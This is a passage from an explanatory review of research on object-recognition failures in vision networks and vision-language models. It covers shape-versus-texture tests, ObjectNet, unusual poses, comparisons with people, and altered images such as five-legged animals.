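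This method shows whether a network recognises a cue at all, which shape bias does not measure. But no image contains conflicting cues, so the method does not test which cue the network follows when they disagree. The outlines and textures also come from different classes, so the preference score would change if the researchers picked clocks that were easier to recognise or strawberries that were harder.

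Kim and colleagues defend their test by showing that it measures more use of shape in networks whose training was meant to encourage it, which the feature-removal test did not do consistently. This comparison is a reasonable check, but it depends on the training having had its intended effect.

### What vision-language models prefer

Gavrikov and colleagues ran the cue-conflict test on chat models that accept images. They gave each model the list of 16 categories and asked which one best described the picture. The table includes ResNet-50 and CLIP for comparison. The last three columns are calculated, with rounding, from the published shape bias and the share of answers that matched either cue.

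| Model | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| CLIP, large | 60% | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4V | 48% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64% | 53% | 30% | 18% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68% | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 74% | 53% | 19% | 28% |

Most chat models chose shape more often than texture, but their shape bias was well below the 96% measured for people. InstructBLIP had the highest shape bias, although InternVL named the shape on more images. InstructBLIP's shape bias is higher because it gave fewer texture answers and more answers that matched neither cue. GPT-4V refused roughly one question in ten, and its "neither" column includes those refusals.

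Learning from text doesn't by itself explain why the large CLIP in the table differs from ResNet-50. A version of CLIP that uses a ResNet-50 to process images has a shape bias of only 21%. The large CLIP uses a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer. Further training on ImageNet's labels lowered the large CLIP's shape bias from 60% to 32%, while the share of its answers that matched either shape or texture fell by only one percentage point.

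A chat model combines an image-processing network with a language model, and the language model also affects the choice between shape and texture. The chat models' shape biases ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than those of their own image-processing networks. Gavrikov and colleagues also examined the probability that three open models assigned to each possible answer. The models usually put nearly all the probability on one option, and the second most likely option was often an unrelated category rather than the one matching the other cue.

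Because these models take instructions, the researchers could ask for a particular cue, for example with "Identify the primary texture in the image." They also had another language model write new prompts and revise them based on the resulting scores. InternVL's shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how often it recognised one of the cues. Its shape bias was 68% with a neutral prompt, so the prompts shifted it much further towards texture than towards shape. The search for prompts used the test images, so the same prompts might have less effect on new ones.

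Changing the image affected shape bias much more than asking the model to go by shape, which had only a small effect. Adding noise, which damages texture, raised InternVL's shape bias to as much as 92%, and shuffling pieces of the image lowered it to 6%.

These chat models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a family of models trained on images alone. Every version of both preferred shape on the researchers' own test. On the original cue-conflict images, two of the three OpenCLIP versions showed no clear preference, so the choice of test can still change the conclusion. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on a set of small cue-conflict images, standard networks still mostly follow texture, while networks that also learn from language shift markedly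 towards shape.

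## Objects photographed in unusual poses and places

Overturned chairs and hammers lying on beds are ordinary sights, but ImageNet has few pictures of them. It draws on photographs that people chose to share online, which tend to show objects upright and in their usual surroundings. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) describes a test set of real photographs that show objects in unusual poses and places.

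### Photographs taken to order

Barbu and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app offered each worker a choice of ten household objects, described in words without an example to avoid steering the worker towards a typical one. It then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. An animated box with labelled faces showed how to turn the object, and the worker lined the object up with it on the screen. Workers usually got within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation.

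The app was as likely to assign a teapot to the bedroom as to the kitchen, so a classifier gains little from using the room to identify the object.

Almost 6,000 workers took 95,824 pictures for ObjectNet, and the researchers kept 50,000, the same number as in ImageNet's validation set. In 23% of the pictures, the worker had photographed a screen showing the object instead of the object. The researchers removed these, partly because they were very easy for classifiers to recognize. ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. It has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

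Six supervised classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the classes the two datasets share. ResNet-152 named only 29% of the ObjectNet objects correctly. Classifiers that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap did not close.

To find the cause, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms for each class by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged over the classes. The best and worst rooms differed by about 15 points. The same procedure gave a gap of 15 points for camera angle and 20 for rotation, and the researchers concluded that the three factors together explain much of the lost accuracy.

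However, ranking the rooms produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. A shared class has about 164 images, or 41 per room. If ResNet-152 had a 29% chance of being right in every room, its measured accuracy would still vary from room to room with a standard deviation of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 0.071

The best and worst of four such figures differ on average by 2.06 standard deviations, or 14.6 points. For the three camera angles, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points. The chance gap is smaller for classes that the network almost always gets wrong, so the room may well have some effect, but we can't tell how much from this analysis. A better analysis would choose each class's best room using half of the images and measure accuracy on the other half.

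ObjectNet's licence forbids training on it, but Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to retrain the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its images. Eight images per class raised the network's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 raised it to 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had added about 37 points on average. A few examples should have helped more on ObjectNet if the network's only problem had been the general look of phone photographs.

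### How much of the drop is due to clutter?

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ObjectNet's pictures often show several objects, while ImageNet's more often show one object close up. A network that names the table under a labelled teapot is therefore marked wrong. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxed regions.

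Their accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the figures Barbu and colleagues had published for whole images, and 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own results on whole images. Borji's results were lower than the published ones, possibly because he ran each network only on the original picture and not on several altered copies. The gain was especially large for bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

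Borji estimates that even a gain of 30 points over the published results would leave the networks at least 15 points below their ImageNet accuracy.

Removing clutter may not explain all of the recovered accuracy, because cropping also removes the room and makes the object larger. On ImageNet, tight crops instead lowered EVA-02's accuracy, perhaps partly because the surroundings there usually fit the object, whereas in ObjectNet they are close to random.

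In a separate experiment, Borji trained three copies of a network on 700 photographs from ten classes. One copy trained on whole photographs, one on crops of the objects' bounding boxes, and one on objects cut out along their outlines. He then tested each copy on 300 new pictures of the kind it had trained on. Accuracy was 66.9% for whole photographs, 78.0% for the crops and 80.3% for the cut-outs, a difference of only seven pictures between the last two. The surroundings therefore hurt accuracy even when the network had trained with them, at least with so few training images.

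Newer models do much better on ObjectNet than models from 2018. In Volkov and colleagues' study of label errors, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2 both matched the label on about 10,850 ObjectNet images. If the study used the same 18,574 images as Borji, each model was right on at least 58%, twice ResNet-152's score. Their scores are probably well above that, since each model will have been right on some images that the other got wrong, and some of ObjectNet's labels are wrong.

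### Searching for poses that fail

With computer graphics, researchers can test far more poses than workers can photograph. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 three-dimensional object models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic, all from ImageNet classes found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They first rendered each object in 36 ordinary views. The network Inception-v3 recognised 83.2% of these pictures, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet's photographs, so using artificial images did not in itself lower its accuracy.

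Poses were chosen at random, each defined by six numbers, three for the object's position and three for its rotation: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways). For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of the poses. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 class names.

The widely quoted figure of 97% misclassified includes random poses in which the object was far enough from the camera to look small, and most of the correct answers came from poses close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how often people could recognise the objects in these random poses. But small size can't fully explain the errors, because the network was far more accurate on balls, which look much the same from every side.

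To find poses that produce a particular wrong answer, the researchers replaced chance with a directed search. Let L be a loss that gets smaller as the network becomes more confident of the chosen wrong class. The program estimates how L depends on each number w_i of the pose by rendering the object twice, with w_i slightly higher and slightly lower:

∂L/∂w_i ≈ (L(w_i + h/2) − L(w_i − h/2)) / h

Here h is 0.001. The program moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers L and repeats this 100 times. For each object, the researchers tried to produce the 50 wrong answers that had come up most often. In the median case, the directed search produced the chosen answer in 92% of attempts and random search in 78%, so an engineer without such a program could still find many failures with random search.

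Small changes in pose were sometimes enough to cause an error. Starting from poses that the network classified correctly, the researchers changed one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. Because this is the smallest of many failing changes, it does not mean that most 10-degree rotations cause errors. The starting poses were also random, and an upright bus seen from the front may tolerate larger rotations.

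### Did the failures carry over to other networks?

Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested other networks on them. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. YOLOv3, which also locates objects, was wrong on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it could be expected to know.

These rates are weak evidence that the networks share specific weaknesses. AlexNet was wrong on 99.67% of random poses, so selecting poses that had fooled Inception-v3 hardly changed its error rate. The wrong answers are better evidence, because ResNet-50 gave the same wrong name as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its errors, far more often than two networks choosing among hundreds of wrong names would agree by chance.

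Training on unusual poses helped mainly with the objects shown in training. Adding random poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training images cut its error rate on new poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven other objects from the same classes fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) repeated the test with 38 newer networks and 17 objects, keeping each object at a fixed size and rotating it about one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 points compared with upright objects, which is serious but far less severe than 97% failure. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for a version of EfficientNet trained on 300 million additional images. Every network did worst when the object was turned by 90 degrees.

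They also measured what happens when unusual conditions coincide. For most networks, a simple product predicted the result well:

P(correct, rotated and resized) = P(correct, rotated) × P(correct, resized)

If rotation and resizing affect accuracy independently, a network that correctly classifies 70% of rotated objects and 60% of resized ones would correctly classify 42% of objects that are both. This helps explain why Alcorn and colleagues found so few correct classifications when they varied all three rotations and the distance together.

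The networks had less trouble with real objects. On pictures taken by people walking around everyday objects, they scored 5.2 points lower on average than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same classes. Four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. However, these pictures probably leave out many of the hardest views, because people walking around a bicycle, for example, don't see it from below.

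### People and models on the same 147 images

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that people would avoid many of the networks' errors. Two years later, they and other researchers tested this with 24 participants in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka et al., 2024). The team chose 51 objects with a clear upright position, such as a cannon, a canoe and a stretcher, and rendered each in 180 random rotations without a background.

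The images were selected using EfficientNet, the best network from the earlier study. For each of the 51 objects, the set includes the upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and, for all but six objects, a rotated view that it got wrong. EfficientNet recognised those six in every rotation, so the set has 51 + 51 + 45 = 147 images.

Every image came with two labels, the correct one and a wrong one to which EfficientNet had assigned a high probability. For the rotated stretcher, the choice was between "stretcher" and "matchstick". With two options per image, guessing would be right half the time.

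Half of the participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering checkerboard immediately followed, to interrupt further processing of the picture, and then the two names appeared. Afterwards, all participants saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

The researchers gave the same choices to five supervised networks and seven vision-language models. For the supervised networks, they compared the scores for the two names and ignored the other 998 classes.

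| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five supervised networks, mean | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
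| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Rotation did not reduce people's accuracy when they had unlimited time, while the supervised networks lost more than 30 points. Google's two Gemini models were the exception. Gemini 1.5 Flash misclassified only about two rotated images, so its score was practically the same as people's.

Ollikka and colleagues can't explain Gemini's result. Gemini may have been trained on more pictures, or on more pictures of rotated objects. Its training data may also have included the same objects, since the researchers downloaded the 3D models from a public website. Repeating the test with newly made objects would rule out the last explanation. It would also be a better test of current models, because the 147 images have been public since 2024.

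When people had only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to the level of the supervised networks. But they did not make the same mistakes. To compare errors, the researchers calculated how often two observers were both right or both wrong on an image, and corrected for the agreement expected by chance. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

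and the consistency of their errors is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the agreement observed. Two observers who are each right on 70% of the images would agree on 58% by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5.

The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. All five networks called a stretcher a matchstick, presumably because of its thin legs, whereas most people identified it correctly even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. People given little viewing time often confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which none of the networks did. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely on an object's overall structure and networks on its details, but they base this on examples and did not vary structure and detail separately.

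### When is a comparison with people fair?

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do in a particular test. The participants made a few errors on upright objects, apparently because they pressed the wrong key or misunderstood one of the names, so an error on an upright cannon doesn't show that they can't recognise one. Researchers should likewise check for other causes before attributing a model's errors to its vision.

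Claude 3 Opus scored below chance on rotated objects. The researchers counted any answer other than the two names offered as wrong, so some of its errors may be failures to follow the instructions. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had misclassified, rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

Unfamiliar images can also make a network fail on objects it is able to recognize. Ollikka and colleagues checked for this by turning the objects only 10 degrees from upright. The five supervised networks classified 91% to 100% of these pictures correctly, so the artificial images and missing backgrounds can't explain the much larger drop on objects rotated further.

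People and models should also be compared on the same task. Barbu and colleagues report that people score about 95% on ObjectNet, but this preliminary figure comes from seven annotators who said which objects were present in a scene. The classifiers' first choice had to match the one recorded label. Borji, who found many of the images hard to recognise himself, points out that these are different tasks. The gap between 95% and ResNet-152's 29% therefore overstates the difference in ability by an unknown amount.

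The choice of images can bias a comparison between people and networks. Almost half of the rotated images in Ollikka's test were included because a network had failed on them. The five supervised networks scored 54.2% on these images and 80.0% on the others, while people did about equally well on both. Leaving out the images chosen for failure, as one analysis does, favours the networks instead, because it keeps only poses that a network recognised.

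Weighting the two halves by how often they occur gives a fairer estimate. The researchers say that EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses. On that basis, the five networks would score

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% = 76.3%

on a random selection, compared with the reported 67.1%. People would still be more than 20 points ahead.

Viewing time is the hardest condition to equalise between people and networks, because a supervised network does a fixed amount of processing for each image while a person can keep looking. Ollikka and colleagues note that in an earlier study, which found networks closing the gap with people on distorted images, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. With more time, they might have kept their lead.

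Their experiment only partly isolates the effect of time. The groups given 40 and 150 milliseconds did the same task, so the rise from 69.8% to 88.4% is good evidence that people need time to recognize objects in unusual poses. In the test without a time limit, however, participants also saw the two names from the start, saw no checkerboard, and had seen every picture before. Any of these differences could account for some of the further rise to 98.9%. The researchers consider the earlier exposure to the pictures unimportant because the untimed test was so easy.

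How long people should see each image depends on why they are being compared with a network. A limit of 40 milliseconds is sensible for testing whether the network processes images as the brain does in the first moments of viewing. People should get the two seconds they would normally take if the goal is to decide whether a program can replace a person who checks photographs.

### Measuring pose in ordinary photographs

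The rendered objects show that unusual poses can cause errors, but not how much pose matters in a standard test set. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) studied this by tagging all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A trained annotator compared each image with three typical images of its class, the ones ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotator marked which of 16 factors differed and described the main difference in words. The factors included pose, background, colour, lighting and whether something blocked the view. The researchers then used the description to choose one top factor per image.

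For each factor, they calculated

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84% overall accuracy, the ratios for texture, blocked objects and subcategory (an unusual type or breed) were between 2.02 and 2.11. With a ratio of 2.1, the error rate is 2.1 times the overall rate of 16%, or about 34%, so the model is right on about 66% of the images with that factor.

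The ratio also equals the factor's share of the errors divided by its share of all images. Texture, meaning an unusual surface such as that of a sheared sheep, is the top factor for 283 images, or 0.57% of the set. The model misclassifies 33.6% of these, which gives about 95 errors, or 1.2% of its 8,000 total. Eliminating all of them would raise overall accuracy by only 0.19 points, by Ng's ceiling arithmetic. A high ratio therefore identifies a weakness, but not necessarily a common one.

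Some ratios are imprecise because they come from few images. For example, only 80 images have another object blocking the view as their top factor, so a measured ratio of 2.1 is compatible with a true ratio between about 1.5 and 2.8.

Pose is one of the factors on which models do comparatively well in ImageNet-X. "Pose" has a much weaker meaning there than in the experiments with rotated objects, so the results need not conflict. Annotators marked it for 80% of the images because it covers any difference in posture or position within the frame, such as a dog lying down instead of sitting. Pose is an image's top factor only if nothing else about the image is more striking, so these images are probably typical in other ways. Overturned buses are too rare in ImageNet to affect the result.

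Incorrect labels may also raise some of the ratios. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's labels with corrected ones and found that the original labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the best models did worst. Recalculating the ratios with the corrected labels would show how much of the weakness comes from the models.

The researchers tagged the images once and used those tags to compare more than 2,200 models, which mostly struggled with the same factors. Training on more images improved accuracy across the factors. Altering the training images had side effects. For example, training ResNet-50 on pictures with randomly changed colours helped it cope with unusual colours and lighting but made it more sensitive to pose.

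## Altered pictures of familiar things shown to vision-language models

Researchers can alter a familiar object itself, not just the angle it is seen from, as with the overturned bus. For instance, they can give a dog a fifth leg and ask a vision-language model how many legs it has. The picture supports the answer five, while the model's knowledge of dogs supports four. The cat with elephant skin posed a similar conflict, but both cues were in the image.

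### A fifth leg and a fourth stripe

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 464 pictures, most of them altered, each in three sizes. To make the animal pictures, they had o4-mini list 100 well-known species and Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and then add a leg. They inspected the results and kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clearly visible: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also used image generators to alter the logos of two shoe brands and three car brands, for example by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They wrote programs to draw flags with one star or stripe too many or too few, chessboards with one piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column.

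The researchers asked about each picture in two neutral ways, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" In several earlier tests, the question contained a false statement, so its wording could have caused some of the wrong answers.

The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five answered every question correctly. On the test pictures, their mean accuracy was 17.05%. The usual answer, such as four legs for a dog, made up 75.70% of all answers. As a share of the errors, that is

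0.757 / (1 − 0.1705) = 0.913

or about 91%. The table gives the figures for six of the seven tasks.

| Task | Accuracy | Usual answer, share of all answers | Usual answer, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.1% | 94.1% | 96% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 99% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 98% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% | 92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 96% |
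| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% | 56% |

The patterned grids contain nothing familiar. Each cell holds dots or tally marks, and their number grows steadily towards the centre except in one cell that breaks the pattern. The "usual" answer for that cell is the number that would fit the pattern. More than half of the wrong answers gave that number, so a regularity within the picture can also mislead a model.

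The seventh task used optical illusions, half of them altered to make the usual answer wrong. In one famous illusion, two equal circles look unequal, and in the altered version they are unequal. These questions have only two possible answers, so nearly every error counted as the usual answer. The average also includes the unaltered illusions. Without this task, mean accuracy is 11.4% and the usual answer makes up 90% of the errors, so the main result hardly changes.

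### Recall or miscounting?

In the study, 96% of the wrong answers about animals were the animal's usual number of legs. If a model had counted the legs but was often off by one in either direction, about half of its wrong answers for a five-legged dog would be "four" and the other half "six".

A model that overlooked a thin or partly hidden leg would also answer "four", so the animal pictures alone can't rule out miscounting. On a chessboard with a missing piece, a model that overlooks pieces should report too few, but 92% of the errors on chess pieces were the usual count, which is one too many when a piece is missing. Answers were also consistent across runs. When the researchers ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times, about 93% of the answers matched the model's most frequent answer to the same question.

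Models should rely less on memory when the subject is harder to recognise. The researchers removed the backgrounds or, in the drawn pictures, made them look very different. Mean accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the usual answer's share of all answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy instead, to 12.56%.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described an early case of written words overriding an object in CLIP's classifications. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

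The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models knew the subjects. It doesn't show that they could count, because knowledge and counting give the same answer for a normal dog, much as some medical questions have the same answer with or without the X-ray. Some of the errors are probably miscounts, because the models were still wrong 62% of the time with the backgrounds removed, and only about 57% of those errors matched the usual answer for the subject.

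People can count the legs if they have time to look. Vo and colleagues showed pictures of animals to 78 participants, who counted correctly for 94% of the altered animals when they had two seconds to look. When they had only a fifth of a second, they were right for 50%, and in about two thirds of their errors they gave the animal's usual number of legs. People also seem to rely on what they already know when they have little time.

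### Pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses

A chat model could lose a visual detail in its image encoder or in its language model. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) suspected the encoder, since most open chat models at the time used the one from CLIP.

They searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP treats as nearly identical but the image-only model DINOv2 clearly separates. The similarity of two pictures' lists of numbers, a and b, is

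cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers took pictures from ImageNet and a web collection and kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2. They then looked at the pairs, identified a difference that CLIP had missed, and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The finished test has 150 pairs and 300 questions.

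A model earns a point only if it is right about both pictures in a pair, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4V scored 38.7%, while the open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%. Four volunteers correctly answered 95.7% of the individual questions. Even if every error fell in a different pair, they would have scored 91.4% under the scoring used for the models.

Tong and colleagues chose pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses, so these scores don't measure how often chat models fail on ordinary pictures. The pairs are especially hard for models that use CLIP. The researchers sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and compared each chat model's results with CLIP's. The correlation across these types was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's encoder, and 0.31 for GPT-4V, whose design is not public. Both figures are rough because there are only nine types.

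Larger CLIP-style models improved on only two of the nine types, colour and the state of an object. Combining DINOv2's features with CLIP's raised the original LLaVA's score from 5.5% to 16.7% and LLaVA-1.5's from 24.7% to 28.0%. The encoder therefore seems to cause some of the failures, but most remained after the change.

### Did the encoder register the extra leg?

Vo and colleagues conclude instead that the image encoder detects an animal's extra leg but the language model overrides that information. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder outputs of LLaVA-OneVision, a small chat model, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was right on 95.26% of new pictures. The full chat model was right on 49.71%, about what guessing would give, and it answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal.

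However, the classifier may have learned to detect traces of editing as a shortcut, because Gemini apparently edited the pictures of five-legged animals one more time than those of four-legged animals. A control would be to edit the four-legged pictures an extra time without changing the legs.

The researchers also ran the experiment on drawings of four or five plain rectangles, which avoids this problem. The classifier reached 99.42% and the chat model 65.52%. The chat model therefore counted poorly even with nothing familiar to recall, and familiar animals made its counting worse. Its language model has only half a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

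The two studies are compatible. Cosine similarity reduces two long lists of numbers to a single number, which may barely change when a few entries differ, but a classifier trained to detect that difference could still do so. The encoder may also capture some details, such as an extra leg, better than others, such as which way a dog is facing.

### Larger pictures, careful prompts and cropping tools

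Low resolution seems to explain few of the models' errors. Tripling the width of the pictures, from 384 to 1,152 pixels, raised mean accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%. Tong and colleagues likewise found that a higher resolution raised the original LLaVA's score only from 5.5% to 6.0%. Resolution probably matters more for small details, since the models scored 0.44% on altered car badges and 17.57% on altered shoe logos, which fill more of the picture.

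Vo and colleagues also tried several ways of making the models look more carefully.

| Help given | Model and task | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer only from what is visible | Five models, all tasks | 17.05% | 18.92% |
| Told to double-check the answer | Five models, all tasks | 17.05% | 19.75% |
| Told to locate each leg, then count | Five models, animals | 2.12% | 2.80% |
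| Cropping and zooming tools | o4-mini, all tasks, largest pictures | 23.18% | 25.08% |
| Two labelled examples | GPT-4.1, animals | 9.52% | 25.27% |
| Two labelled examples and a hint | GPT-4.1, animals | 9.52% | 60.81% |
| Two labelled examples and a hint | o4-mini, animals | 0.18% | 8.30% |

The hint was that the animal had an unusual number of legs. One of the two examples had five legs, so GPT-4.1 could have guessed "five" without counting. With o4-mini, the hint and examples reduced the share of answers giving the usual number from 97% to 13%. Most of the new answers were also wrong, so the model still could not count the legs even when it stopped relying on recall.

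The cropping tools improved accuracy only slightly, partly because o4-mini used them on only about 30% of questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 51.59%, but this may overstate the benefit because the model chose when to use the tools and might have used them on easier questions. On animals, it used them about 40% of the time and was right in only 8% of those cases. Requiring the tools on a random half of the questions would give a fairer estimate.

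On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models' reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. Models may reason longest about the hardest questions, so the fall does not prove that extra reasoning hurts accuracy.

Training a model to count helped far more than any prompt that didn't reveal the alteration. Molmo-72B counted the legs of altered animals correctly 90% of the time when it marked the position of each leg before giving a total. Moondream reached 74% with only two billion parameters, so a model doesn't need to be large to count the extra leg.

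### Failing to detect, to recognise or to understand

A wrong count doesn't show whether a model missed the fifth leg, mistook it for something else, or registered it and answered "four" anyway. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) distinguished between failures like these in models' descriptions of 200 unaltered scenes. Half were photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection, and half were film frames showing complicated social situations. The nine models ranged from a 2017 captioning program to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

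The researchers asked each newer model to describe a scene in one sentence and compared its description with people's descriptions. If the model left out an important object, such as a torch in someone's hand, they asked it whether the person was holding anything.

- If the model answered no, they recorded a detection error.
- If it noticed an object but gave it the wrong name, they recorded a recognition error. In one scene, an early Gemini model mistook a wall lamp for a second gun.
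- If it named the object correctly but had left it out of the description, they recorded a scene-understanding error. The same Gemini model recognised a hospital ward, for example, but didn't mention it.

They counted objects that were not in the scene at all as hallucinations.

On the film frames, the four models from before the chat era wrote worse descriptions than the lowest-ranked human ones. The five chat models wrote descriptions nearly as good as the highest-ranked human ones and rarely made any of these errors. Detection, recognition and hallucination errors lowered a description's quality the most, so making fewer of them probably explains much of the improvement.

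The follow-up questions may make detection errors look rarer than they are. Asking whether someone is holding an object suggests that they are, so a model that had overlooked the torch might still say yes. "Scene understanding" also has a narrow meaning here, since leaving out a recognised object is different from misjudging what is happening. The quality scores came from GPT and Gemini software that compares the meanings of sentences. Murlidaran and Eckstein checked these scores against human ratings for only three of the older models, so the scores may be biased towards the newer ones.

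One type of error, "spatial dependence", remained common. The researchers covered a third of each picture at a time, measured how much the description changed, and recorded this error if the regions that mattered most to a model differed from those that mattered to people. This comparison uses a correlation across only three regions per picture, which can vary widely by chance. On the MS-COCO photographs, the error rate was about the same for all nine models, as it would be if most of these errors were noise. A model can also write a good description while relying on a different part of the picture than people do.

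These results don't contradict Vo's, because a one-sentence description of a dog in a park can be correct even if the writer never noticed a fifth leg. Vo and colleagues tested more directly whether models notice such changes by showing them the normal and altered animals side by side and asking whether both had the same number of legs. The models correctly said no for only 12% of the pairs, although guessing would have been right half the time. Asking about a particular leg, as Murlidaran and Eckstein did with missing objects, could show whether the models had failed to detect it.

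### Which failures have newer models overcome?

Vo and colleagues later added two models from 2025. Grok-4 scored 17.71% overall, no better than the earlier models, while GPT-5 scored 30.72%. GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 84.72% of the time, compared with 44.10% for the best earlier model, but it was right on only 4.76% of the altered animals. The overall scores are slightly uncertain because each model's published score for game boards is identical to its score for patterned grids, which may be a copying error.

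By late 2025, the best models had largely stopped overlooking or misnaming important objects in ordinary scenes. GPT-5 had mostly stopped making errors on altered pictures of chess pieces, but not on those of legs, logos or flags. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the remaining failures persist. The chat models tested on CLIP's confusing pairs are older still, dating from 2023.

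A current model may also have already trained on the pictures used in these tests. Vo and colleagues published their pictures in May 2025, about three months before GPT-5 came out. Training on them probably doesn't explain GPT-5's success with chess, because that training should have helped with the animals too. The risk is greater for later models. Tong's pairs have been public since January 2024, and the pictures came from existing collections that models may have trained on even earlier.

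Murlidaran and Eckstein addressed this concern by testing the chat models on 100 pictures that had never been online. The models' descriptions were again close to people's in quality. For the altered pictures, researchers could remove a different chess piece or give a dog six legs instead of five. A model that had memorised "five" as the answer for altered dogs would then be wrong.

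## Whether failures found by hand hold up on new images and other models

Researchers usually report a failure after noticing that a model misclassifies certain images. Measuring the failure rate on those same images is uninformative, because they were selected for the model's errors. The model may do better on similar new images, and another model may classify both sets correctly.

### Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong

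Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this kind of selection deliberately in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to find unaltered photographs that people recognise easily and classifiers get wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that any mistake would be serious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They then downloaded photographs of these classes from Flickr, iNaturalist (a website for sharing wildlife pictures) and other sources.

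The researchers ran ten crops of every photograph through two versions of ResNet-50 and discarded the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as mistaking a lynx for a Persian cat, at most 15 times. Graduate students then picked out clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

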